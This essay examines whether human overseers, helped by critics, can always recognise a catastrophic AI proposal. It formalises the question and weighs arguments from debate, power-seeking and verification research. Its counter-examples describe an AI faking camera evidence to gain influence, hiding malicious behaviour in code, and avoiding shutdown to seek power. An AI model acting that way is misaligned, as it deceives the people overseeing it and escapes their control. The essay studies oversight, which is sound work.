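# Can human overseers always recognise a catastrophic AI proposal as bad when shown it?

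## What exactly is being claimed?

The objection hypothesis is that every catastrophic proposal from an artificial intelligence (AI) system has an objection that a human could understand and would rightly act on, while good proposals have no equally convincing one. It applies wherever people approve or reject an AI system's work, such as a product design, software or a plan, before it takes effect. If the hypothesis is true, people could safely act on the work of systems that know far more than they do, provided that somebody finds the objections and the people in charge heed them. If it is false, some catastrophic proposals would pass human review even if the reviewers had the best possible help.

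Governments already recommend approvals of this kind for AI agents, systems that take actions on their own. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Singapore's framework for such agents advises organisations to define checkpoints at which a human must approve an action, and cautions that human reviewers are prone to fatigue and bias. In some of its case studies, organisations sort actions by severity, reversibility and whether a human can feasibly oversee them, and do not let the agent take any in the highest tier. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, list human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They add that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself.

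Human approval can also be a formality. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe automated systems that include a human only to tick a box, with no provision for that person's own judgement. They argue that oversight fundamentally requires the ability to detect failures. The objection hypothesis concerns that ability in the extreme case where the AI understands the proposal much better than the person approving it.

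### Proposals, judges and catastrophes

A proposal is anything an AI puts to people for approval before it takes effect, such as a plan, a design, code, a research result or advice. The judge, or overseer, is the person or group that approves or rejects it, with limited time and knowledge. An objection is a stated reason to reject a proposal, and a critic is a person or an AI whose task is to find objections. Using critics is one method of scalable oversight, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as letting weaker but trustworthy supervisors, either humans or smaller models, constrain stronger systems.

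Writers define "catastrophe" differently. Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, means any event that people would not accept even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses a stricter definition, under which hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but destroying all life on Earth is catastrophic. The objection hypothesis concerns only proposals that would cause vast and irreversible harm if people carried them out, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control. It does not cover merely bad proposals, like a wasteful factory or a drug that does nothing, because people can usually absorb such mistakes and correct them later.

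In an invented example, an AI proposes a new industrial coolant that is cheap, does not burn and passes the standard toxicity tests. The AI supplies a 400-page dossier, and a panel of five has three weeks to decide. Unknown to the panel, the coolant decays into sixty compounds, one of which never breaks down. Leaks carry it into farmland. After about thirty years, the soil holds enough of it to kill the bacteria that supply crops with nitrogen. Harvests fail worldwide, and nobody can remove the compound. The proposal counts as catastrophic whether the AI intended this outcome or overlooked it.

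### Four claims of different strength

The sentence "people would recognise such a proposal as bad" can mean at least four things. To distinguish them, let C be the set of catastrophic proposals and O the set of objections that the judge can understand in the time available. The judge's verdict is J(p) on a proposal p alone, J(p, o) after hearing an objection o, and J(p, o, r) after also hearing the AI's reply r. A critic K is a method that takes a proposal p and, with feasible effort, returns an objection K(p) in O. ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

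| Claim | With quantifiers | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided recognition | ∀p ∈ C: J(p) = reject | The judge rejects every catastrophic proposal on reading it. |
| Existence | ∀p ∈ C ∃o ∈ O: J(p, o) = reject | For every catastrophic proposal there is an understandable objection that would make the judge reject it. |
| Findability | ∃K ∀p ∈ C: J(p, K(p)) = reject | Some feasible critic finds such an objection for every catastrophic proposal. |
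| Robustness | ∃K ∀p ∈ C ∀r: J(p, K(p), r) = reject | The critic's objection still prevails after the best reply the AI can give. |

An overseer without help would not recognise the coolant proposal as bad. The dangerous compound appears on page 212, in a table of sixty compounds, with an accurate note that it showed no effect in a ninety-day test. To find the problem, the overseer would have to ask what happens in year thirty, and nothing on the page would lead them to ask.

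Existence holds here. Someone who knew the facts could tell the panel that the compound does not decay, so each year's leaks add to the last, and steady leaks will bring the soil to thirty times the first year's amount by year thirty. They could add that this level kills the bacteria, as a test in a flask confirms. A panel without a soil chemist can follow that without understanding the other 399 pages. The claim requires people to understand the objection, which is much easier than understanding the proposal, and nobody needs to have thought of the objection yet. The formula also includes the verdict, because a panel could follow every step and still not judge the proposal to be bad.

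Even if an objection exists, the panel may not be able to find it in time. Suppose that each of the sixty compounds might disturb any of 500 biological processes. That gives 30,000 pairs, and a laboratory that tests one pair a day would need about 82 years to test them all. A hundred laboratories would need 300 days, and the panel has three weeks. Once someone names the right pair, though, one day's test is enough to check it. Existence and findability differ in the order of their quantifiers. For existence, the proposal comes first, and each proposal may have a different objection, which someone might reach by luck or insight. Findability requires a method K, chosen before any proposal is seen, that works on every catastrophic proposal, including kinds that nobody foresaw.

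Suppose that a critic does find the objection in time. The AI replies that levels of the compound fell during a field trial, that results from a flask may not hold in a field, and that the manufacturer will monitor the soil and stop sales at the first sign of harm. Measured levels did fall in the trial, but that was because rain had washed the compound below the depth at which the instruments took samples. The panel understands the objection but cannot check why the levels fell, finds the reply reasonable, and approves the proposal. To persuade the panel, the critic would have needed an argument that this reply would not answer, for example that monitoring only helps if someone can remove the compound afterwards, and nobody can.

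*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the same pattern of alternating quantifiers. It proposes that two AIs argue before a human judge, each rewarded for winning. A two-step exchange is written as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that the opening speaker wins if some statement x leads the judge H to say yes to the question q whatever the opponent's reply y. In robustness, the critic is the opening speaker and the AI is the opponent, and the critic must also be able to find the opening statement with feasible effort.

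The four claims cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. Robustness implies findability (if saying nothing counts as a possible reply), and findability implies existence. Unaided recognition also implies findability and existence, since the judge would recognise the danger even if the critic said nothing. It does not imply robustness, because the AI may still persuade a judge who spots a danger alone that there is nothing to worry about. The objection hypothesis is the existence claim plus a condition on good proposals. Relying on it for safety also requires findability and robustness.

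### Why good proposals matter

Without that further condition, the claims are empty, because a judge who rejects everything satisfies all four formulas. A judge who gives way whenever a critic says "this might be dangerous" satisfies at least the ones about existence and findability, since a critic can say that about any proposal. The same warning would block both a vaccine and a doomsday device if it persuaded the judge, and neither if it didn't, so the verdict gives no information about the proposal.

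A valid objection must therefore move the judge against bad proposals and leave good ones standing. With G for the set of good proposals, the strictest version is ∀g ∈ G ∀o ∈ O: J(g, o) = approve, meaning that no understandable objection ever sinks a good proposal. That is probably too much to ask of human judges. A softer version gives each objection a score s(p, o) for how strongly it moves the judge against proposal p, and requires a threshold t that separates the two groups:

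max over o of s(p, o) > t > max over o of s(g, o), for every p in C and every g in G.

In the hypothesis, "no equally convincing one" means that the best objection to any catastrophic proposal is more convincing than the best objection to any good one.

Imagine a second coolant with an almost identical dossier, except that its most stubborn compound loses half its quantity every year. If leaks add an amount a each year, the total in the soil approaches a + a/2 + a/4 + …, and so levels off at 2a. The harmful coolant reaches 30a. A critic could give the same speech about build-up against either coolant, and the panel needs to notice the half-life on page 212 to see that the speech is true only of the harmful one. The AI's reply can direct the panel to that number. Allowing replies therefore makes good proposals easier to get through, but it also makes catastrophic ones harder to keep out. Once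 the AI may answer, the strict condition relaxes to ∀g ∈ G ∀o ∈ O ∃r: J(g, o, r) = approve, so a good proposal needs only some successful answer to each objection.

Irving and colleagues faced the same difficulty with AIs that claim ignorance. They want the judge to reward an AI for admitting that a question is too hard, but only if it successfully argues the point, because debate would be useless if this admission worked for every question. The Alignment Research Center states both parts of the requirement for a "catastrophe detector" that checks the suggestions of an AI engineering assistant. The detector should have a reasonable chance of catching everything catastrophic, and it should be possible to find a useful assistant that almost never sets it off. The Center acknowledges that it does not know how to build such a detector. The detector would also be a weaker, trusted AI, not a human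 panel, so the parallel with the objection hypothesis is close but incomplete.

An overseer can therefore make two kinds of error, approving a catastrophic proposal (a missed catastrophe) or rejecting a good one (a false alarm). *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors for both. Before each irreversible action by an agent in a simulated back office, the supervisor must either let the agent proceed or use its only intervention of the run. Letting the agent make a mistake counts against the supervisor, and interrupting an agent that was going to succeed can too.

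In a high-stakes setting, where a single wrong approval can be a disaster, approving a catastrophic proposal is far worse than rejecting a good one. False alarms still matter, partly because catastrophic proposals are presumably rare. Suppose a judge reviews 10,000 proposals a year, of which one is catastrophic and the rest are good. If the judge catches the catastrophic one but wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the good ones, about 100 of the 101 rejections are mistakes. That could well create pressure to be more lenient. A judge could instead refuse every proposal he or she does not understand, which would be safer but would cause many more false alarms.

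### Where the hypothesis comes from

A short search found no standard statement of the objection hypothesis. Writers on AI oversight mostly assume it without stating it, and the formulation above is a reconstruction from works that come close to stating it.

As early as May 2016, Christiano rejected relying on unaided humans to recognise catastrophic actions by powerful systems, because such actions might look inoffensive to a human judge. He wanted the judge to be a team of humans and AIs more competent than the system under review. His model assumes that someone or something can label a catastrophe correctly. He also made the team's success conditional on solving what he called informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the problem using an overseer B, who cares about some quantity U and rewards an agent A for each action y. The reward B(y) has to be an efficient estimate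 of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot know which actions B overrates. That is hard to achieve even when B is smarter than A.

The nearest thing to a first statement of the hypothesis is the central claim of "AI safety via debate" (Irving et al., 2018): "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In a way, this covers both halves of the hypothesis, since a misleading objection to a good proposal is also a lie that somebody must refute. But the claim is about a debating game, and mainly about true and false answers. The paper extends it to danger in a single passage, where one AI has constructed an answer with bad consequences and its opponent warns the judge while most of the answer is still hidden. The paper adds that this works only if its safety claims are true, and it treats the central claim as an empirical question for any particular setting.

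*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), an exchange between two AI safety researchers, contains a version of the claim that is closer to unaided recognition. Rohin Shah wrote in November 2021 that if an AI only states plans and humans execute them, a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the humans to realise where it leads. He offered this as a reason why such systems would stay safe up to a higher level of intelligence, and did not claim that people would recognise every dangerous plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was much more pessimistic, replied with the example of megabytes of instructions for building nanomachinery, which no human could check.

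Developers rely on related assumptions. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, a structured argument that its models are unable to pursue hidden aims undetected, assumed that human oversight of AI systems inside the company would work at least as well as oversight of employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects in a counter-case that the company asserted this without demonstrating it, and that review capacity is unlikely to grow as fast as the volume of AI output.

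## Why think every catastrophic proposal has an objection people could understand?

Writers on AI oversight have rarely defended the objection hypothesis directly, so the case for it relies on their arguments about related questions, such as whether people can safely delegate research to AI. The simplest argument starts from the premise that disasters are easy to describe.

### Understanding the outcome without the mechanism

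A person needs no chemistry to understand the sentence "this would kill everyone". That suggests the following argument:

1. Every catastrophic proposal leads to an outcome such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control.
2. Any adult can understand a plain statement of that outcome.
3. Anyone who believed the statement would reject the proposal.
4. Therefore every catastrophic proposal has an objection that people can understand and would rightly act on.

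The problem is with the word "believed", because people can understand a claim and still have no grounds for believing it over a denial. In the coolant example, if the critic says only that the product will end farming and the AI answers that it won't, the panel understands both statements but has no reason to believe one over the other.

A critic who gives the same warning about every proposal doesn't help the panel, but a more selective critic does. Suppose again that one proposal in 10,000 is catastrophic, and that the critic says "this would kill everyone" about 90 per cent of catastrophic proposals and only 1 per cent of good ones. A warning then raises the chance that a proposal is catastrophic from 0.01 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. A cautious panel might well reject a proposal with that level of risk, but it would be relying on the critic's record rather than the content of the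 objection.

People can believe a warning without understanding the mechanism if the critic has a good record or an experiment supports the warning. Someone who knows nothing about toxicology can still see that a rat has died. But critics have no record of correct warnings about kinds of catastrophe that have never happened, and nobody can run an experiment in which farming ends. The argument therefore shows only that the conclusion of an objection can always be put in plain words. It doesn't show that the reasons for believing it can be.

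### When people carry out the plan themselves

People who carry out a plan learn about it as they go, and this might give them grounds to object. Shah's argument about an AI that only states plans, from his exchange with Yudkowsky, relies on people noticing where a plan leads.

The argument assumes that the plan does nothing unless people carry it out, and that people stop if they see that it leads to extinction. So any plan that does cause extinction must be, in Shah's words, "complicated enough that the humans executing those plans don't realize" where it leads. Shah was summarising a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who would have had reservations about the second assumption. Ngo thought that plenty of people would be willing to use AI systems for things that could destroy the world.

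Even if both premises are true, the argument does not establish the objection hypothesis, because it describes the plans that would get past people but leaves open whether any exist. The hypothesis requires that no plan is too complicated for people to judge once they have heard the best objection they could understand. Shah himself listed systems that state their plans among approaches that "don't solve the problem" but raise the level of intelligence an AI would need to cause a disaster.

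Suppose plans can be ranked by how hard it is to foresee their outcome. Let h be the difficulty of the hardest plan whose outcome people can foresee, and let c(a) be the difficulty of the hardest working plan that an AI of ability a can devise. As long as c(a) is below h, the AI cannot cause extinction by surprise. If c(a) keeps rising with ability, it eventually passes h and this protection ends. A good critic helps by raising h, but the hypothesis is true only if h, with the best possible objections, stays above c(a) however able the AI becomes.

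Whether a higher threshold is enough depends on what people want from the AI. Shah saw a non-trivial probability that it would last until AI could help with a "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for an action large enough to stop some careless developer from destroying the world. Yudkowsky replied that having humans execute the plans is no significant improvement if the plans are supposed to be powerful enough to save the world. Plans too weak to have huge consequences would be safe, he said, but then the AI would be of no more strategic use than a rock. He used the example of nanomachinery instructions that nobody could check to argue that very powerful plans are also uncheckable. The crux is whether some plans are useful enough to matter but simple enough for people to foresee their consequences. Neither offered a way to measure that.

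The word "complicated" has to cover a plan's consequences as well as its instructions, which may be simple. The coolant plan, for example, is to manufacture the compound and put it in refrigerators. Factory workers would notice nothing odd, and by the time farmers noticed a problem, the compound would already be in the soil. Carrying out a plan provides a useful warning only if some sign of the harm appears while people can still reverse it.

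### Catastrophes that take power from people

If catastrophic proposals had nothing in common, critics might need a new kind of objection for each one. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020), AI researcher Alexander Turner gives a reason to expect a common feature. He conjectures that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives."

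A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and it is optimal if no other policy does better by the agent's goal. Turner calls a goal aligned if all its optimal policies do what people want, counting only policies that remain optimal as the agent cares more about the future. An agent's power is its ability to achieve many different goals. A catastrophe for an agent is something that destroys its ability to get what it wants. An objective catastrophe does this to many agents with different goals.

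An asteroid strike is an objective catastrophe because it ruins the prospects of agents as different as people, AIs and trout. Tying a shoelace would be a catastrophe only for an imaginary agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied one. Turner thinks most catastrophes for people are objective, since people who still have energy, resources and time can still build a future they value.

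He derives the conjecture from two claims. The first is that humanity's long-term prospects stay reasonably good as long as people keep control over the future. The second is that, realistically, an agent has an incentive to take that control only to gain power for its own goal. He illustrates the incentive with two agents, Ogre and Giant, that both want as much power as possible. Ogre needs resources for most things it might want to do, and Giant will keep those resources from it, so Ogre gains by dethroning Giant even though it has no ill will toward Giant.

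Applied to the objection hypothesis, the argument would run as follows:

1. Most catastrophic proposals are catastrophic because they take power from people.
2. People can understand an objection of the form "after this, you could no longer undo it or manage without it".
3. Therefore one familiar kind of objection covers most catastrophic proposals.

Suppose an AI offers to run a country's ports with scheduling software that no engineer fully understands. A minister can still ask who would run the ports in year five if somebody switched the software off. If nobody could, because the last trained dispatchers would have left by then, the minister can understand that problem.

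The conclusion covers only "most" cases, which falls short of the hypothesis's "every". Turner names exceptions. An "evil" goal that values harming people for its own sake would lead to catastrophe without any need for power. An AI could also cause a catastrophe by accident, for example by mismanaging a power grid and triggering a nuclear war. He considers only a single capable AI acting in the real world or somewhere comparably complex, and sets aside the risks that arise when many actors deploy such systems. One commenter on the post noted that the conjecture is informal. Another pointed out that "catastrophe" in Turner's sense has more to do with losing control than with suffering. The commenter's example was that an asteroid strike would also end torture, while an AI that set out to hurt people could be much worse. Turner agreed that his catastrophes need not be the worst possible outcomes.

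In a warning added to the version on his website, TurnTrout, he says that the post wrongly treats reward functions as specifying an AI's goals. He came to think that rewards shape the AI's internal workings during training rather than giving it a goal. A trained system may therefore behave quite differently from the optimal policy for its reward, which is the policy the conjecture describes.

Philosophers have also questioned how far power-seeking would go. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents with many goals, that such agents would probably pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the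 rule of law. Anyone arguing that AI would seek catastrophic amounts of power would have to show that it lacks any comparable restraint.

Thorstad then examines theorems that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. Reward at each step counts γ times as much as reward at the step before, where γ is between 0 and 1. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future reward, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

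Roughly, the theorems show that a state with more options has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling rewards among states. An agent that has been shut down can only stay shut down, so under most of the shuffled rewards an agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its actual values, and counting the ways those values could be shuffled reveals little about what they are. In one of his examples, an agent values eight states at (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). The first state is shutdown, so the agent shuts itself down. If the first and last values are swapped, it prefers to enter a room instead. In another example, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. The theorem then favours Dreamland, which would be an easy fix for the danger. If one replies that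 a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting options is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the worry about shutdown loses its support as well. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is less dismissive. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may have limited predictive value.

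If Thorstad is right, AI is less dangerous than Turner feared, but the argument for the objection hypothesis is weaker. That argument depends on most catastrophic proposals being of one recognisable kind, however rare such proposals are. Suppose that out of 100 catastrophic proposals, 90 would take power from people because the AI sought it and 10 would be accidents. An objection about power then covers 90 per cent of them. If power-seeking is only a tenth as common and the number of accidents stays the same, the objection covers 9 out of 19, which is fewer than half.

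The coolant may well be one of the accidents. A critic could still ask whether people could undo its effects, which would be useful even if no human or AI meant any harm. But the eradication of smallpox was also meant to be irreversible, so this question alone does not separate good proposals from bad ones.

### Cutting a long explanation into steps

The evidence for an objection may be long and technical, but the physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people could still understand it in principle, because they are "universal explainers". A human brain can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory, and people can extend both with paper and computers. On this view, no explanation is beyond people in the way that algebra is beyond a dog. There is some explanation of why a catastrophic proposal is catastrophic, so if Deutsch is right, people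 can understand it, perhaps after somebody has broken it into small steps.

Deutsch's argument allows unlimited time, but overseers have limited time and memory. Suppose an explanation has a million steps and each takes a minute to check. Someone working eight hours a day can check 480 steps daily, so the whole explanation would take more than eight years of ordinary working time. The coolant panel, with five members and fifteen working days, could check 36,000 steps, or less than 4 per cent.

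A million people could check one step each, which might work for a formal proof, where each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. In an ordinary argument, the meaning of a step often depends on everything before it, so a person who sees only one step may be unable to tell whether it is sound. If checkers wrongly fault one sound step in 10,000, they will make about 100 mistaken complaints about a flawless explanation of a million steps, and somebody will have to work out whether any of the complaints are right. Computers can check the steps that are formal, but then the judge has to trust both the computer and whoever translated the question about soil into formal terms.

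If Deutsch's argument is sound, the hypothesis can't fail because a catastrophe depends on ideas that no human could grasp. The hypothesis then depends on whether a short enough objection exists. One often should, as in the coolant case, because an objection only has to expose one fatal flaw. But universality doesn't guarantee that every catastrophic proposal has a flaw that can be explained so briefly.

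### Is checking easier than producing?

A judge may be unable to think of an objection, even a short one. Many people are optimistic that the judge could still understand it when shown, because checking work usually seems easier than producing it. Christiano relies on that idea in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He disputes Yudkowsky's view that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He writes that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

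When a reader asked for examples, Christiano first said that a mediocre researcher in his own field, theoretical computer science, can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Confirming that quantum mechanics explains known phenomena is easier than inventing it, and testing a quantum computer is easier than building one. He added that checking software is easier than writing it if the author explains it clearly and supplies good tests, and the reviewer can try it out.

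If Christiano is right, a judge could check objections from a far more capable critic, since objections are also work that someone else has produced. That would establish much of what the hypothesis requires, but it would not show that every catastrophic proposal has an objection to check.

Computer science has a precise version of this idea. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Problems of this sort belong to a class called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. In symbols, the answer for an input x is "yes" exactly when ∃w: V(x, w) = accept, where w is the certificate and V is the checking procedure. The length of w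 and the running time of V may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means that some questions in NP are hard to answer without the certificate.

The existence claim has the same form, with the proposal as x, the objection as w and the judge as V. If "is this proposal catastrophic?" behaved like a question in NP, every catastrophic proposal would have a short objection that the judge could check, and the judge would reject every objection to a good proposal. That is almost exactly the objection hypothesis, so the comparison with NP is not independent evidence for it. One would first have to show that questions about catastrophe behave like questions in NP.

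John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, makes the general point in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). NP contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP implies only that producing a solution can be harder than checking it when checking is easy. In his counterexample, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. One commenter suggested a more modest example. Multiplying two primes is easy, but someone given only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

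Another commenter applied this to dangerous plans. Showing that a plan contains no hidden world-ending message is closer to a class called co-NP, in which the "no" answers have short certificates. One hidden message is enough to prove the plan unsafe, but proving it safe means ruling out every possible message. This asymmetry helps the objection hypothesis, which requires only evidence that bad proposals are bad. But the commenter added that checking whether some actions are the first half of a strategy to take over the world might be harder still, more like a class called PSPACE. The check may involve every countermove people could make and every reply to it, and there may be no short certificate either way.

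Wentworth thinks that ordinary life is full of things that are hard to check. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as a chair or a keyboard, he would usually find avoidable flaws he had never noticed. For instance, he has often had a sore neck at a desk without realising that the position of the screen made him hold his head at a bad angle. Readers replied that he could still judge a chair more easily than build one. He answered that people cannot easily check every property that matters, and that with AI, a single property nobody could check could be fatal if survival depended on it.

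The sore neck is weaker evidence against the objection hypothesis than against unaided checking. Wentworth had not found the objection himself, but it is easy to follow and test once somebody points out that the screen is in the wrong place.

Code review raises the same issue. Wentworth doubts that someone who receives a large piece of software from a contractor can confirm that it does what they want and has no security holes. Tools for proving programs correct exist, but stating precisely what a program should do can take as much work as writing it. A respondent on Wentworth's post conceded that finding a security hole is hard, since a defender has to search all the code for something an attacker could have hidden anywhere in it. But the respondent argued that checking a correct claim that a particular hole exists is quite easy in practice, and that AI systems could make such claims for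 human reviewers. This argument is very nearly the objection hypothesis applied to software.

How much checking people need depends on what is at stake. Wentworth argued that reviewing scientific papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every error; if a missed error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The respondent answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching misconduct. That may be enough when the stakes are low, but it is not enough when they are high, because even a reviewer who has a 60 per cent chance of catching each catastrophic proposal, independently of the others, would catch all of ten such proposals only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

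If a program is too tangled to understand, reviewers can return it and ask for a clearer one. That may delay or block good work, but it does not let a hidden flaw through. A program that looks obviously fine because of a trick is more dangerous, because the reviewer wrongly believes they have checked it. The respondent expected that somebody could then point out the trick, and that the reviewer would no longer think the program obviously fine. As evidence, the respondent cited results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. In the entries the respondent had looked at, a layperson could recognise the attack fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

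Something similar happened with the four colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof for eleven years, believing they had checked it. Percy Heawood then refuted it with a map on which Kempe's method fails. This clear objection had been available throughout, but nobody had found it.

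Wentworth argued that the lack of counter-examples is weak evidence, because if some flaws are so obscure that people cannot verify them even when told, people would mostly fail to recognise those cases too. The respondent proposed looking for intermediate cases, in which a flaw takes one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to verify, and seeing how far the difficulty rises. They also suggested using fields where the truth eventually becomes known. If Alice claims that a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by attacking the program. Similarly, a flask test can settle the coolant's effect on bacteria, but the panel would have to rely on argument to judge the build-up over thirty years.

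## Which catastrophic proposals might have no such objection?

A counter-example to the objection hypothesis has to work even against a critic who knows everything about the proposal and describes the danger as clearly as anyone could. The hypothesis is false if the panel would still approve the proposal, or would reject a good proposal just as readily after a similar speech. Writers on AI risk have suggested several candidates, usually while arguing about something else. All of them concern outcomes that people would agree are bad.

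### Proposals too large to read

The most familiar candidate is the nanomachinery plan from the exchange between Shah and Yudkowsky. The judge sees megabytes of instructions that direct small manipulators to place trillions of atoms. The harm comes from the finished machines, which might copy themselves without limit using sunlight and air, and nobody could discover that by reading the instructions. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this problem because they talk about AI in vague terms. They imagine the AI supplying complete recipes for protein factories when asked how powerful its help would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe that help would be.

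He gives the general argument in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Any plan that changes the world's course, and that people could not already carry out themselves, must depend on facts that the AI has worked out and people don't know. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to predict everything the plan will do. If they could predict all the effects of an AI's actions, he says, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that field. He concludes that there is no "pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and that people could safely use to save the world after checking it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

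The argument is weakest where it moves from "people cannot foresee all the results" to "people cannot check the plan". As with the hidden world-ending message, knowing of one disastrous result is enough to reject a plan. A critic could tell the panel that the machines copy themselves and that nothing in the instructions makes them stop. Engineers could then extract the part of the file that controls copying and simulate it. The file's size is also less of an obstacle than it seems. If five megabytes of instructions place a trillion atoms, each byte accounts for 200,000 atoms on average, so the same instructions must repeat many times. A critic needs to describe a repeated pattern only once.

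Yudkowsky could answer that the panel still has no safe way to approve a good plan of this kind. That is true unless some critic reliably finds the flaw in every bad plan, in which case the panel could approve any plan that drew no convincing objection. But his conclusion could be right even if every dangerous plan had a clear objection, as long as nobody could find it. He also limits his claim to what people can do in practice and in time. He writes that none of the difficulties in the essay would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

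### Many small changes

An AI managing a country's water supply might propose 10,000 adjustments to pumps, valves and chemical doses. A reviewer could check every adjustment and correctly find each one harmless on its own, even though together they would cause harm.

If the harms simply add up, the objection is easy to state, because the critic only has to give the panel the total. Let hᵢ be the harm from change i, and let T be the total harm at which the water supply collapses for good. Every hᵢ may be too small to worry about, but the proposal is catastrophic if h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₀₀₀₀ > T.

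The harm may instead come from a combination of changes, such as adding two chemicals that are safe apart but poisonous together. There are about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three among 10,000 lines, so finding the harmful combination could take even longer than in the coolant example, but the critic would only have to name two or three lines. The explanation would have to be long only if thousands of changes interacted and no small group of them revealed the danger. Even then, the critic could describe the end state and the panel could ask for a simulation.

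The problem is worse when the changes arrive as separate proposals over many years. Yudkowsky (2015) raised a version of it in a discussion with Christiano about an AI that predicts what its human supervisor would say instead of asking. Suppose the supervisor would make some vital remark about once in a hundred rounds. An AI that always predicts the most likely response would leave the remark out every time, because in any single round the supervisor probably wouldn't make it. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that after 99 rounds without the remark, it would be very likely on the hundredth, and leaving it out then would be a large and visible error. But Yudkowsky added that there might be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million rounds.

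He thought the disagreement went deeper than this example. He compared building a safe AI to building a space shuttle that explodes if one seal is at the wrong temperature, and he thought Christiano did not share his sense that enough minor-seeming flaws add up to automatic death.

Human overseers can remedy this by keeping a running total across proposals. If there is a point of no return, the proposal that crosses it is catastrophic given everything already approved, and overseers can cite the total as their objection. Somebody has to keep the record and know which quantities to add, and the rules have to let each panel consider earlier approvals as well as the proposal in front of it. If the decline has no point of no return, there may be no single catastrophic proposal to reject, so the hypothesis could be true and still give no protection.

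### Harm outside the evidence

Christiano imagines a plan that tampers with the evidence people use to judge it. An AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will record after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos would get high ratings. Because it models the world better than they do, it can find a plan that quietly gains influence and uses it to show the cameras faked scenes. These scenes can look better than any real future, so this plan gets the highest rating. Its harmful steps might be configuration settings that open a security hole and an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

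One remedy would be a second AI that tells people what happens off camera, for example what code is really running on a computer. Christiano replies that finding a good model of the world takes far more computation than an AI can do while answering a question, and produces too many intermediate results to store. No assistant or debater can therefore retrace the work in small pieces, so people cannot learn the off-camera facts. They could refuse to use the model, but competitors who used it would outperform them.

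Irving and colleagues put the basic problem more simply: two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. Suppose that a proposal is safe if a hidden coin shows heads and catastrophic if it shows tails. Call it g in the safe case and p in the catastrophic one. The judge sees the same document and the same evidence in both cases, so every objection o is equally convincing in both:

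s(p, o) = s(g, o) for every o.

The best objections to p and g therefore get the same score, so no threshold t can separate them. A critic who knows that the coin shows tails can say so, but a dishonest critic can say the same when it shows heads. A judge might believe a critic with a good record, but would then be relying on the record rather than the objection. Without such a record, a cautious overseer would reject the proposal in both cases, which prevents the catastrophe but causes a false alarm whenever the coin shows heads.

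If real proposals like this exist, the objection hypothesis is false, but Christiano does not claim to have shown that they do. He invents such stories to test whether a training method would hold up in the worst plausible case, and he considers this kind of failure pretty likely eventually but far from certain. Most harms also leave traces. In the coolant example, a deeper probe would have found the compound that the rain had washed down. The counter-example works only if no probe, experiment or independent camera could reveal the difference while people could still act on it.

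### Ideas that the judge lacks

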